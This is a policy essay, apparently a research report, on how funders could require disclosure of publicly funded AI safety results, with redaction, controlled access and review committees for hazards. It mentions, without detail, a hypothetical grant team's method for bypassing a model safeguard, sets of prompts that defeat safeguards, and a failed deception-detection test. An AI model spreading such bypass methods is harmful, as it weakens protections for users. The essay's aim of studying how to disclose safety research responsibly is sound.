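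Applicants could opt out through a simple online form, and their choice had no effect on whether they won the grant. According to Austria's research promotion agency, FFG, they could also opt out later, either while preparing the grant agreement or during the project through an amendment. A project could also stay in the pilot and withhold individual datasets if it recorded the reasons in its data plan.

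Participation was 65% in the core areas, where openness was the default, and 14% elsewhere, where projects had to volunteer. The Commission's choice of core areas may explain some of that gap, and projects that joined the pilot did not necessarily open all their data. Still, the figures suggest that a mandate can keep much of its effect even when opting out is easy. The 35% opt-out rate also overstates secrecy, since some of those projects had nothing to share. AI safety projects with company partners might opt out more often, because intellectual property was the main reason for opting out.

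The pilot's record-keeping was a more serious weakness. The Commission wanted to learn what stops projects from sharing data, according to WBC-RTI.info's *Commission launches pilot to open up publicly funded research data*. But a project that opted out completely did not have to write a data plan, so it never had to list what it was withholding. Spichtinger and Siren argued that every project should write a plan, even if all its data stayed closed, and Horizon Europe now requires this.

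### Controlled access and delay

Under controlled access, people have to apply to see a result. NIH uses this system for much of the human genetic data it funds. Researchers request data from a database called dbGaP and explain how they plan to use it, and an NIH committee decides whether to grant access. A funder could use the same system for a set of prompts that defeat a safeguard, giving them to developers and academics working on a fix. It would need staff to vet applicants, and each person it approved would add to the risk of a leak.

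Delayed release suits hazards that are likely to end. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the vendor about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A company that runs a model on its own servers could use that time to repair a safeguard. But if the flaw also affects models that anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, and people may still be able to exploit the flaw when the delay ends.

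### Redaction in agreements with outside evaluators

Two AI companies and the outside organisations that assess their models recently agreed on terms for publishing sensitive findings. These private agreements deal with the same conflict between disclosure and secrecy that a public funder would face.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. METR will see much of this material and publish its conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto these conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR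 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

A company that can redact an unwelcome report but not block its publication can still remove evidence, so readers have to take the conclusion on trust. This is less of a problem when the summary comes from an evaluator who has seen the full evidence and has no stake in the result than when the company writes it.

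In November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can weaken a report as much as a redaction if the company releases the model before the report comes out.

Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then judge how much a report's omission of a subject means. Before publishing any findings from its six-week pilot, Transluce similarly described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* what it planned to assess, what it expected to publish and under what conditions.

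Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing access. Apollo had planned to send six people for four months to study models in training, testing and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) had already reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

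Whoever is right in this dispute, any rule that deals only with publication leaves a gap, because a company that limits what an evaluator can look at has less need to redact the report. A university that depends on a company for access to a model faces the same problem. Its grant could forbid the company to censor the paper, but the company could still refuse to let the researchers run the most revealing tests.

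### Announcing a weakness without the method

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or reveal how to exploit the weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

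Defenders can still act on the statement without knowing how the attack works. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, so organisations such as banks can protect themselves by switching to those. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Withholding the details also caused confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced the discoveries and found no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency, issued a separate notice that day calling the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. The joint statement clarified where the findings came from, but bitcoin owners still could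 not tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures was affected.

Anthropic had been much more open in July about two other cryptographic findings. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in detail. The company's practice therefore seems to depend on whether an attacker could use the finding now. A funder could apply the same test to results from its grants, but it would need its own experts to avoid relying on the grantee's assessment.

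### Exceptions that are too broad or too narrow

A broad exception is most likely to defeat a duty when the party that benefits from secrecy also decides whether the exception applies. "Legitimate interests" could cover almost any result that a company would rather keep private. Horizon Europe reduces this risk only for data, by requiring deposit and written reasons for using the exception. Its wider duty to disseminate results has the same exception but no requirement to record when it is used.

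Under a disclosure duty, a grantee who wants secrecy would have a reason to call a result hazardous. Such claims are especially hard to check because the evidence for them is the material the grantee wants to withhold. For example, a company whose safeguard had failed could argue, perhaps correctly, that publishing the failure would help attackers. Random audits like those in the biological research policy could help. Researchers under that policy have the opposite incentive, to call their work harmless so that it gets funded, but an auditor with access to the full result could test either claim.

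A narrow exception creates the opposite danger, that researchers will publish hazardous results before officials can restrict them. Suppose a university had found the cryptographic weaknesses with an ordinary, unclassified federal grant. Under NSDD-189, unless another law applied, the agency would have to either classify the work or let the researchers publish it. The agency could ask them to wait but not require it, so they could legally post the method online while officials decided.

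When open-access rules apply only to papers that researchers choose to publish, researchers can withhold a dangerous finding, as the example team did with its attack method. The record of open-access mandates therefore provides little evidence of how often a duty to disclose every result would force the release of a harmful one.

A funder can later release a result it wrongly withheld, but it cannot take back a published attack. In doubtful cases, it is therefore safer to withhold the method and review the decision soon afterwards. Existing rules are weak on review. NSDD-189 requires agencies to look again for work they should classify, but not for work they could open. Anthropic and OpenAI did not set a date for reconsidering what they had withheld, although the risk should fall as more organisations switch to the newer standards.

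## Designing a disclosure duty for publicly funded AI safety work

A funder that wants its grantees' safety results to reach the public has to decide what triggers the disclosure duty, which outputs it covers, where they go and under what licence, how to check compliance and punish breaches, and who can grant exceptions. The record of existing mandates supports some answers over others. This section combines those answers into an illustrative duty, which no funder has proposed.

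The nearest published design is the code of eight principles in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Under the code, researchers would report null results, keep a public log of what they withhold, and accept random audits. Journals, funders or laboratories could adopt it. Nobody has tried the code on real grants, and Navaie describes it as a proposal still to be validated.

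### The trigger: a report at the end of the grant

A disclosure duty that applies only once a paper exists leaves researchers free to drop disappointing results, and they often do. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments run through a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, which let them include unpublished studies. Studies with strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than those with null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. Only 20% of the studies with null results were published, according to EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014). Most of the loss happened before the work reached a journal, and a rule about accepted papers has no effect at that stage.

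The evidence from AI is thinner but similar. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers, and all eight got zero for reporting failures and null results alongside successes. The standard is demanding, though, and Navaie chose the papers as illustrations. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of them the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

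Reporting every result as it arrives would close this gap but overwhelm the funder with debugging runs. A report on the whole grant is more practical, and one British funder has made it work. The Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which pays for studies of treatments used in the National Health Service, requires a final report in every contract. It withholds part of the money until it receives the report, and it publishes almost all reports in its own free journal, whatever the studies find.

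*Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder* (Turner, Wright and colleagues, 2013) traced 628 HTA projects whose reports were due by December 2011. Of these, 582 (92.7%) had published reports and another 19 were expected to follow. Only two projects never submitted a report, and both dated from 1993, before the programme had its current procedures. Of the projects from after 2002, 98% had published or were about to.

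Other medical funders have lower publication rates. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* puts the published share of completed projects at 74%, and *Italian program for independent research on drugs* gives a 77% chance of publication within nine years. *Time to publication for NIHR HTA programme-funded studies* (Chinnery, Young and colleagues, 2013) cites 68% for NIH-funded trials. These figures count articles in outside journals, whose editors can refuse them, so part of HTA's lead must come from owning a journal that accepts nearly everything, an arrangement another funder can copy. Turner and colleagues also worked at the centre that manages the programme, which gave them an interest in a good result.

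Funding from HTA's parent body, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), does not seem to be enough on its own to get results published. In *The impact paradox*, a study of 88 projects on intellectual disability, projects NIHR had funded were not significantly more likely to have published results than those it had only supported. The sample was too small to rule out a large difference, but the finding fits the idea that HTA's contract and held-back payment matter more than the source of the money.

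The evidence therefore favours a final report, with a separate rule that grantees deposit papers when a journal or conference accepts them. The funder still has to define what counts as a result. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American medical funder, requires its final reports to cover every aim and outcome in the approved protocol. An AI funder could have grantees list their research questions at the start, update the list as the project changes, and answer each one at the end. The report would also have to include unplanned findings about whether a safeguard works.

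Speed matters more in AI than in medicine. The median HTA project took 22 months from the end of the study to publication, and in that time an AI company might have replaced the model a safety study examined. A funder could require a short report, without peer review, within three months of the end of the research. A grantee who discovers that a safeguard already in use has failed should tell the funder within days, much as American biologists must now report newly dangerous work within 24 hours.

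### The outputs: the files behind each claim

A sensible disclosure duty would require grantees to release the files that support each claim in their reports. A report without evidence is easy to write but hard to check, while releasing every log would use up a small grant.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that would help. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would require a "claim inventory" from authors who assert that an advanced model is safe enough or adequately protected. The inventory would list each claim, its scope and the material needed to evaluate it. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the material would be the prompts, the instructions for judging answers, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model.

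Vishwarupe and colleagues designed the inventory for peer review, but it would also help a funder that doesn't know which datasets to expect. Officials could check whether each claim on the list has its files. The list should name code and transcripts, since a general data rule can miss both. Null results need entries too, because otherwise a team could shorten its list by making no claims.

The amount of work required to support a claim should depend on the decisions that rely on it. Navaie asks exploratory researchers for little more than clear labels on conjectures, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a list of known uncertainties. The full set of duties applies only to claims that people use to justify releasing a model or making policy. A funder with grants as small as £50,000 would need a similar scale to keep the cost of preparing files in proportion to the grant.

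### The place and the licence

AI safety papers often appear first on arXiv, as *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) points out, and code tends to go on GitHub. A funder gains nothing by requiring researchers to post their papers elsewhere. But a GitHub page is not permanent, so researchers should also deposit code and data in a permanent repository.

HTA's journal is the most thorough option for final reports, but it is expensive to copy because its reports average about 50,000 words and go through editorial review. NIHR Open Research is a cheaper outlet. Its *Document Guidelines* allow end-of-grant reports to be published without peer review once the editorial office has approved them.

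An AI safety funder could skip the journal and use an existing general repository that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. It would then need only a public index of its grants, with links to the report, papers and files from each one. The index should include grants that have no outputs yet, since auditors could find missing clinical trial results only because the registry listed the trials. Canada's underused health repository is a warning against building a new archive and expecting researchers to fill it.

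Plan S is the better model for licensing reports and papers, because CC BY permits more reuse than NIH's licence. Code needs an open-source licence. The funder should also take an explicit right to publish the final report itself, so that a grantee can't keep a submitted report private by failing to upload it. DSIT's licence over its grantees' reports is unclear about whether DSIT has this right.

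### The check and the sanction

NIH's experience with a voluntary policy is a strong argument against relying on goodwill, and the record on clinical trials shows that a legal duty with few reminders does little better at getting results reported on time. HTA's method is simpler, because the programme withholds part of the grant until the report arrives. If an AI funder held back 10% of an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000, it would withhold £45,000. Losing that sum would matter to a university but would not stop its other research, so officials would have less reason to hesitate over enforcement than NIH officials had with trials.

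The payment should depend on whether the report is complete, never on whether the results are good. An official can check completeness against the list of research questions and the claim inventory. The funder would send a reminder before the deadline and mark late reports on the public index.

Neither step would catch a false report. Navaie suggests that funders audit a random sample of projects and choose some major claims by lottery for another team to reproduce. Funders would also set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for researchers who try to refute prominent claims. That would be £1.35 million to £2.7 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or three to six average grants. This is a lot to spend on an untested idea, though the need looks real. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. A funder could begin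 with the random audits, which cost less.

*Examining the role of funders in ensuring value and reducing waste*, a case study of PCORI, a well-established funder, counts public posting of all study results as a strength but lists enforcement of key policies among the areas that still need work.

### The exception and who rules on it

Horizon 2020's pilot showed that many grantees will use an easy exception, and that the funder learns little about what they withhold unless it requires them to record it. Navaie's design deals with both problems. It has four levels of disclosure: full release, release with dangerous details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release with an immediate announcement that the material exists.

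Under Navaie's code, a committee decides which level applies. Its members are the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and at least one outside expert. They record who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level they chose and when they will review the decision. A public log lists the type of material, the level, the review date and the members' names. Anyone can challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

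A funder should change this arrangement so that the lead researcher presents the case and the other committee members decide. The lead researcher knows the material best but may want to hide a failure or avoid trouble with a partner. The funder should appoint the other members, since a university that chose its own committee would have similar reasons to please a company.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would also limit the use of claims whose evidence cannot be shown even to confidential reviewers. Authors could still mention such a claim, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. This is a good defence against unsupported claims of safety, but it does nothing to expose hidden failures, because a company that wants to hide a failure loses nothing by giving up the right to cite it. A funder therefore needs the committee as well.

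Trade secrets need a narrower rule. Researchers interviewed for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* said their industrial partners typically take 30 to 60 days to check a paper before publication, and one researcher mentioned delaying tactics. The funder could give partners 30 days to mark specific confidential details and treat silence as consent to publish. Partners could remove details of how a model works, but not the finding that its safeguard failed.

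Material that might help an attacker should stay closed until the committee rules, but material that a partner merely considers valuable should become public when the 30 days run out, even if the committee has not ruled.

### The duty applied to one grant

Suppose the duty had applied to the university team from the earlier example, which studied safeguards on AI models. The team's null result came from a test of deception detection, and its attack method bypassed a common safeguard.

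| Output | What becomes public under the new duty | What existing mandates require |
|---|---|---|
| Two journal papers | Accepted manuscripts on the day of publication, with the files behind their claims | The papers, under all four sets of rules; the files under some |
| Preprint | The text, already online, plus its transcripts and code | The text only under Horizon Europe; the data under NIH's policy if the plan includes them |
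| Null result | The method, the result and the transcripts, within three months of the end of the research | The finding only under Horizon Europe, with no fixed deadline |
| Evaluation dataset | A description and sample questions at once; the full set for vetted researchers, then for everyone after a review date | The data under NIH's policy if the plan includes them, and under Horizon Europe unless the team justifies keeping them closed |
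| Attack method | A log entry with the type of material, the people who ruled on it and the review date | Nothing unless it appears in a paper, except under Horizon Europe's general duty and its security limits |

The disclosure duty would change little for the papers and most for the null result, which the team had not written up. Another group with the same idea for detecting deception could read why it failed, and might use the transcripts to check whether a different scoring rule would have worked. The team would need some days to write the report, whereas repeating the experiment could take months of another group's grant.

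The attack method is a harder case. The affected developers would get it in confidence and could repair their models. Everyone else would learn only that something exists, and even that can cause trouble, as the vague warnings about encryption did. The committee might need to keep the log entry general until a repair is ready. Still, outsiders could ask on the review date why the method remained closed, which they can't do when a team keeps a finding to itself.

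Some material would remain undisclosed. If a company had run part of the deception test on its own servers and kept the logs, the university could describe the test but not release the logs. The team's hundreds of trial runs would also remain private, except any that supported a claim or answered a listed question.

### Objections to the transfer

A disclosure duty would probably add most for results that never become papers. Franco and colleagues found that strong results were much more likely to be written up than null results, even among academics with good career reasons to publish. Many AI safety researchers already post their work, so for a theory project whose only product is a paper, the duty would largely add paperwork, and the final report could be a page with a link. Disclosure may also have commercial benefits. *Fiscal Transparency and the Benefits of Government-Funded Research*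 (2025) links disclosure about government-funded research to later inventions, mostly by companies in other areas of technology that had no government funding.

A more serious worry is that companies will refuse to take part. Public research on advanced models depends on them to some degree. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* recommends that the government work with industry partners who can share computing power and frontier models. Companies already restrict outside research. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research on their flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings.

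No published study appears to have counted how many companies or academics turn down grants because of disclosure terms. The nearest evidence concerns a clause asking for reasonable prices on resulting products, which NIH included in its research agreements with companies from 1989 to 1995. Opponents of such clauses point out that NIH signed an average of 32 agreements a year from 1990 to 1995, then 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997, after it dropped the clause.

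*The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love 2021) shows that most of this jump came from a new type of agreement for sharing research materials, which did not exist before 1996. In 1997, NIH signed 121 of these agreements and 32 standard ones. It had also signed 32 standard agreements in 1995. Love concludes that the figures are not compelling evidence of a chilling effect.

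His own yearly figures don't rule out some deterrent effect from the clause. Standard agreements averaged 32 a year from 1990 to 1995 and about 41 from 1996 to 2001, a rise of more than a quarter. But NIH's budget grew by about 80% between 1995 and 2001, which could easily explain the rise. The clause may have put off a few companies, but it clearly did not drive most of them away. A limit on prices also threatens profits more directly than a duty to publish does, although an AI company might fear an embarrassing test result just as much.

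The Montreal Neurological Institute is a case closer in subject, since it gave up patents and adopted open science across the whole institute. *Motivating participation in open science by examining researcher incentives* found through interviews with its staff that relations with industry were a key area of resistance. The feared loss of partners does not seem to have happened. The institute's delegates told a workshop described in *Identifying the challenges in implementing open science* that companies had moved quickly to form partnerships on open terms. *Accelerating Translational Research through Open Science* names Thermo Fisher Scientific, which agreed to develop antibodies and other research materials with the institute.

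These reports come from people with a stake in the policy and leave out the companies that stayed away. Thermo Fisher also stands to gain when more laboratories study a disease, whereas an AI company that opens its model to testers risks unfavorable findings about its own product. Projects that need an unreleased model therefore still face a real risk that the company will refuse access. Similarly, one HTA study ended because a third party would not release data it needed.

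A funder can reduce the risk by negotiating access once for all its grantees, as library consortia do with publishers. It could agree on the 30-day check and the redaction rules in advance, so that no university has to argue with a company alone. If a company still refuses, the funder has to choose between losing the project and weakening the duty. It could make an exception for a test that nobody can do any other way, and announce the exception.

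A duty could also lead academics to avoid questions that are likely to end in a public failure, or to write reports too vague to be useful. There is little direct evidence on whether it would affect their choice of questions. The held-back payment should not make them more cautious, since it depends on reporting and not on success, but concern about a reputation for failed experiments might. The funder could tell its selection panels to count a well-reported null result in an applicant's favour.

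PCORI's experience is relevant to the problem of empty or flattering reports. It sends every final report to peer reviewers, who can demand changes but cannot stop publication. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) examined 64 reports and found that reviewers or editors had identified spin, meaning language that makes results look better than they are, in 55 (86%). Report authors changed 38 of those reports in response and gave a satisfactory reason for leaving another nine unchanged. The study did not test whether the final versions were free of spin.

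The improvements from reviewing reports did not carry over to journal articles. The reviewers' comments applied to 44 related articles, and 27 of these contained the same spin. The rate was about the same for articles accepted before and after their authors received comments from PCORI's reviewers. Grantees write flattering reports, but a funder that pays for review can correct many of them, and the corrected report may contain less spin than the published paper. At $1,000 per paper, the figure NIH used as an example for paid reviewers, reviewing reports from 60 projects would cost about $60,000. Reviewers could start after the first version is published, so that they don't delay it.

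The biomedical record may also be a poor guide because it depends on institutions that AI safety lacks. NIH has a central repository, PubMed Central, and its grantees expect to apply again, so the threat of losing the next award gives them a reason to comply. The Alignment Project may not hold a second round. Existing archives and a public index can replace most of what PubMed Central does, but repeat funding is harder to replace, so there is a further reason to hold back money from the current grant. Once a grantee has received the last payment, though, the funder has little leverage over a paper that comes out a year later.

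Steady, long-term government funding could change the situation by giving grantees a reason to protect their record. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that only the federal government can pay for research on AI assurance at the scale and with the consistency it needs.

### Registration, rewards and tax credits

A funder might prefer to make openness easier or more attractive instead of mandating it. One method is for researchers to register a study before they run it, so that readers can see what they set out to test. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend this for AI, along with larger samples and the publication of negative results. They acknowledge that registration can lengthen projects and add stress, which would matter for grants of four to six months. NeurIPS workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021 attracted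 few submissions compared with the main conference.

Registration works best when it comes with a promise to publish. In a Registered Report, a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites Scheel and colleagues' comparison of psychology papers, in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. The gap is very large, though the promise may not explain all of it, because researchers chose the format themselves and may have used it for riskier ideas. Registration without such a promise has a weaker record, since many of the NIH-funded trials in the inspector general's audit had no results in the registry by the deadline.

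Credit for open work is even cheaper, but it did not work in the best test of it. In *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?*, Rowhani-Farid, Allen and Barnett (2017) found that researchers had tested only one incentive, a badge on papers with open data. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) then ran a randomised trial with 160 articles, offering the badge for half of them. According to *Incentivising research data sharing*, the offer did not motivate authors to share, and sharing was low in both groups.

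Badges may also reward data of little use. The same review describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 psychology articles with open-data badges. The checkers succeeded without help for nine articles and with the authors' help for another six, but could not fully reproduce the results of the other ten. Navaie proposes bounties and career credit for people who find flaws in safety research. These might work better because they reward checking, but nobody seems to have tried them on this kind of research.

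Paying for documentation has a clearer purpose, since lack of time is one of the main obstacles to sharing. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest funding conference workshops that give researchers a reason to write up negative results. A funder could also add a month's salary to each grant for preparing files. The award terms would have to state clearly that such costs are allowed. FAS (2026), commenting on the American grant rules, found that one draft National Science Foundation guide ruled out publication costs in its summary but permitted them in its text. Money for documentation would support a mandate well, but there is no trial showing that it would work in place of one.

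Some recent American proposals would apply to organisations that a grant condition would not cover. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) recommends a 25% tax credit for company spending on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, subject to security considerations and redaction. A company with $10 million of qualifying spending would receive $2.5 million, far more than the largest Alignment Project grant.

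ARI argues that publication would also let outsiders judge whether the credit was paying for meaningful research. But a company could meet a loosely worded condition by publishing only its most flattering results, and a tax office would struggle to judge whether a redaction was necessary. The credit would need a list of the funded projects, a report on each and an independent ruling on exceptions, much like the grant duty.

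Another approach is to pay for testing outside the companies. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* envisages a network of research institutes at universities or non-profits, with stable funding free of commercial pressure, that would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. These institutes too would need access that companies often deny to outsiders. A bill introduced in the US House on 3 December 2025 would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant programme for safe AI models and research. The bill's stated purpose in AIP's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025) does not mention publication. A disclosure duty would be easiest to add at this stage, before anyone has accepted a grant on other terms.
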